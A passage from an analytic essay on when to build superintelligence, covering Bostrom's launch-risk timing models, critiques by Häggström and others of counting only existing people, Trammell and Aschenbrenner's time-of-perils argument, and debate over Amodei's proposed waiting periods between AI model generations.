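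Discounting can also make the best wait very long. If the launch risk starts at 80% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years. At an annual death rate of 1 in 40, almost nobody alive today would live to see that launch, so the result is practically equivalent to never launching.

Bostrom also considers that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, the best delays before building superintelligence are somewhat longer, but they rarely change dramatically.

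Letting the rate of safety progress vary over time changes the results more. In the later models of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, researchers learn most just after developers build an AGI but before they deploy it, because they can then study the real system. Bostrom assumes in most of his scenarios that launch risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after that point, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly afterwards. Launch risk nearly halves in those 16 months. At a constant 5% a year, it would fall by only about 6% over the same period.

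Suppose AGI is five years away and launch risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they would do best in both cases to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress after AGI arrives, which is plausible, though its size is a guess.

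In another version, nobody knows the launch risk, and tests give imperfect information about it. The seven possible starting risks, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely and average 50%. Under the best policy in the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk that the launch kills everyone from 20% to 17%. Testing helps by allowing an earlier launch if a system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing.

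People's interests in the launch date also conflict. With *k* at 10%, someone with ten years left to live would accept a launch risk of about 50%, while someone with 60 years left would accept about 14%. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would tend to launch earlier, since the old and the sick have fewer years to lose. An effective anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence would favour a later launch, because people would have more time to wait.

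### Objections to counting only existing people

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He was shocked that Bostrom, whose earlier work had stressed the enormous number of people who might live in future, now left them out. Bostrom does say that he is examining one moral view and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He thinks authors are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if politicians might treat it as advice.

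Häggström also objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk on everyone's behalf, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. In the comments below an online copy of the paper, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision about an operation and still want an analysis of the risks.

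Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk extinction for a tiny chance of immortality. By the 97% rule, medieval people should have accepted a 96% chance of extinction for a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years. Almost nobody alive today would think they had the right to do so.

Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it could be part of a more complicated view. He added that governments act more as if they care about existing citizens than about all possible future people. Another commenter cited a survey in which people who were asked a simple question about extinction did not consider it uniquely bad. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

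A small addition to Bostrom's simplest case shows how much this matters. Let *V* be the value of humanity's later future, measured in years of life for each person alive today. To keep the sum simple, suppose that future is safe unless a launch destroys it. Launching now is then better than never launching if

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *V*)

When *V* is zero, the threshold is 97%. If people value humanity's future as much as another 1,400 years of their own lives, it falls to 49%. With Bostrom's 2013 estimate of 10^18 future years of human life on Earth, or about 125 million years for each living person, it falls to about 1 in 92,000. The critics are right that Bostrom's conclusion depends mainly on leaving out future people. His calculation is still useful for predicting what people might do if they put their own survival first.

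### Whether the present danger is temporary

Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends all other existential risk. If considerable risk remained afterwards, launching would be just as dangerous but bring less benefit. The assumption is a version of Thorstad's "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad argues that high existential risk weakens the case for reducing it. His argument fails if the time of perils hypothesis is true, but he doubts that anyone has defended that hypothesis well.

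Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer an economic argument for faster technological development. They start with a model in which the yearly risk of a human-caused catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If advanced technology never brings that risk close to zero, a catastrophe is certain in the long run, however fast technology develops. If advanced technology does bring the risk close to zero, faster development can make a catastrophe less likely by shortening the dangerous period.

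For example, suppose humanity has to pass through ten levels of technology, each with a risk of 0.1% a year, before reaching safety. Staying at any level indefinitely would eventually be fatal. If each level lasts ten years, the chance of reaching safety is about 90%, and if each lasts five, it is about 95%.

This doesn't explain why risk would ever fall, so the model also includes a government that can give up some consumption for safety. Suppose that doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, while consuming only half of what is possible cuts it to a quarter. A society with twice the technology can then consume as much as before and face half the risk. Richer people also have more reason to make this choice, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk may therefore rise at first, while people are poor enough to accept new dangers, and fall later.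 Economists have described a similar curve for pollution.

The argument shows that a temporary period of danger could result from sensible policy, but not that humanity is in such a period. In a forum comment on an earlier version, Thorstad suggested that its conclusions depended on safety research cutting risk exponentially and fast enough, though he hadn't checked this in detail. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current model avoids his criticism. The result still depends on a government that responds well to new dangers, and they accept that a sufficiently extreme policy failure could reverse it.

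Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is also weaker for superintelligence than for technology in general. It applies when every technology speeds up together, but a race to build AI could speed up AI more than safety research. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. The argument also works best for state risks. If each of the ten levels brought a single 1% risk instead of a yearly one, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 90% at any speed. They accept that the effect of acceleration on such transition risks is ambiguous.

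### Amodei's proposal for a wait between model generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he proposed a specific limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, and that they can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

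This is a fair criticism of timing models in which launch risk falls automatically as the years pass. The risk falls only if people do the work needed to reduce it, and it could rise during a delay if less careful developers caught up. Bostrom lists similar ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to secret or military projects, or computing power might build up and make later progress more abrupt.

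Amodei opposes a general pause. He proposes instead that developers be required to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic has said it will voluntarily adopt a 14-day version as an experiment. Unlike Bostrom's pause, which comes once, before AGI is fully deployed, this wait would recur with each major advance and restrict only one use of the model.

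The delay would probably be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay would be short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the one being held back. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

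At the 10% yearly rate of safety progress used above, a 126-day delay would reduce a launch risk of 10% to about 9.7%. At the 70% rate that Bostrom imagines just after AGI arrives, the same delay would reduce it to about 6.6%. Waiting is therefore much more valuable when researchers can study the dangerous system itself and the developer uses the time to do so.

Critics think the proposal falls far short of what is needed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that six generations with 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and says Anthropic should consider giving up the project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small, and points out that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if that claim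 is true.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Bostrom sees advantages in a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new law and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts any current lead at a few months, far less than the years Lifland wants.
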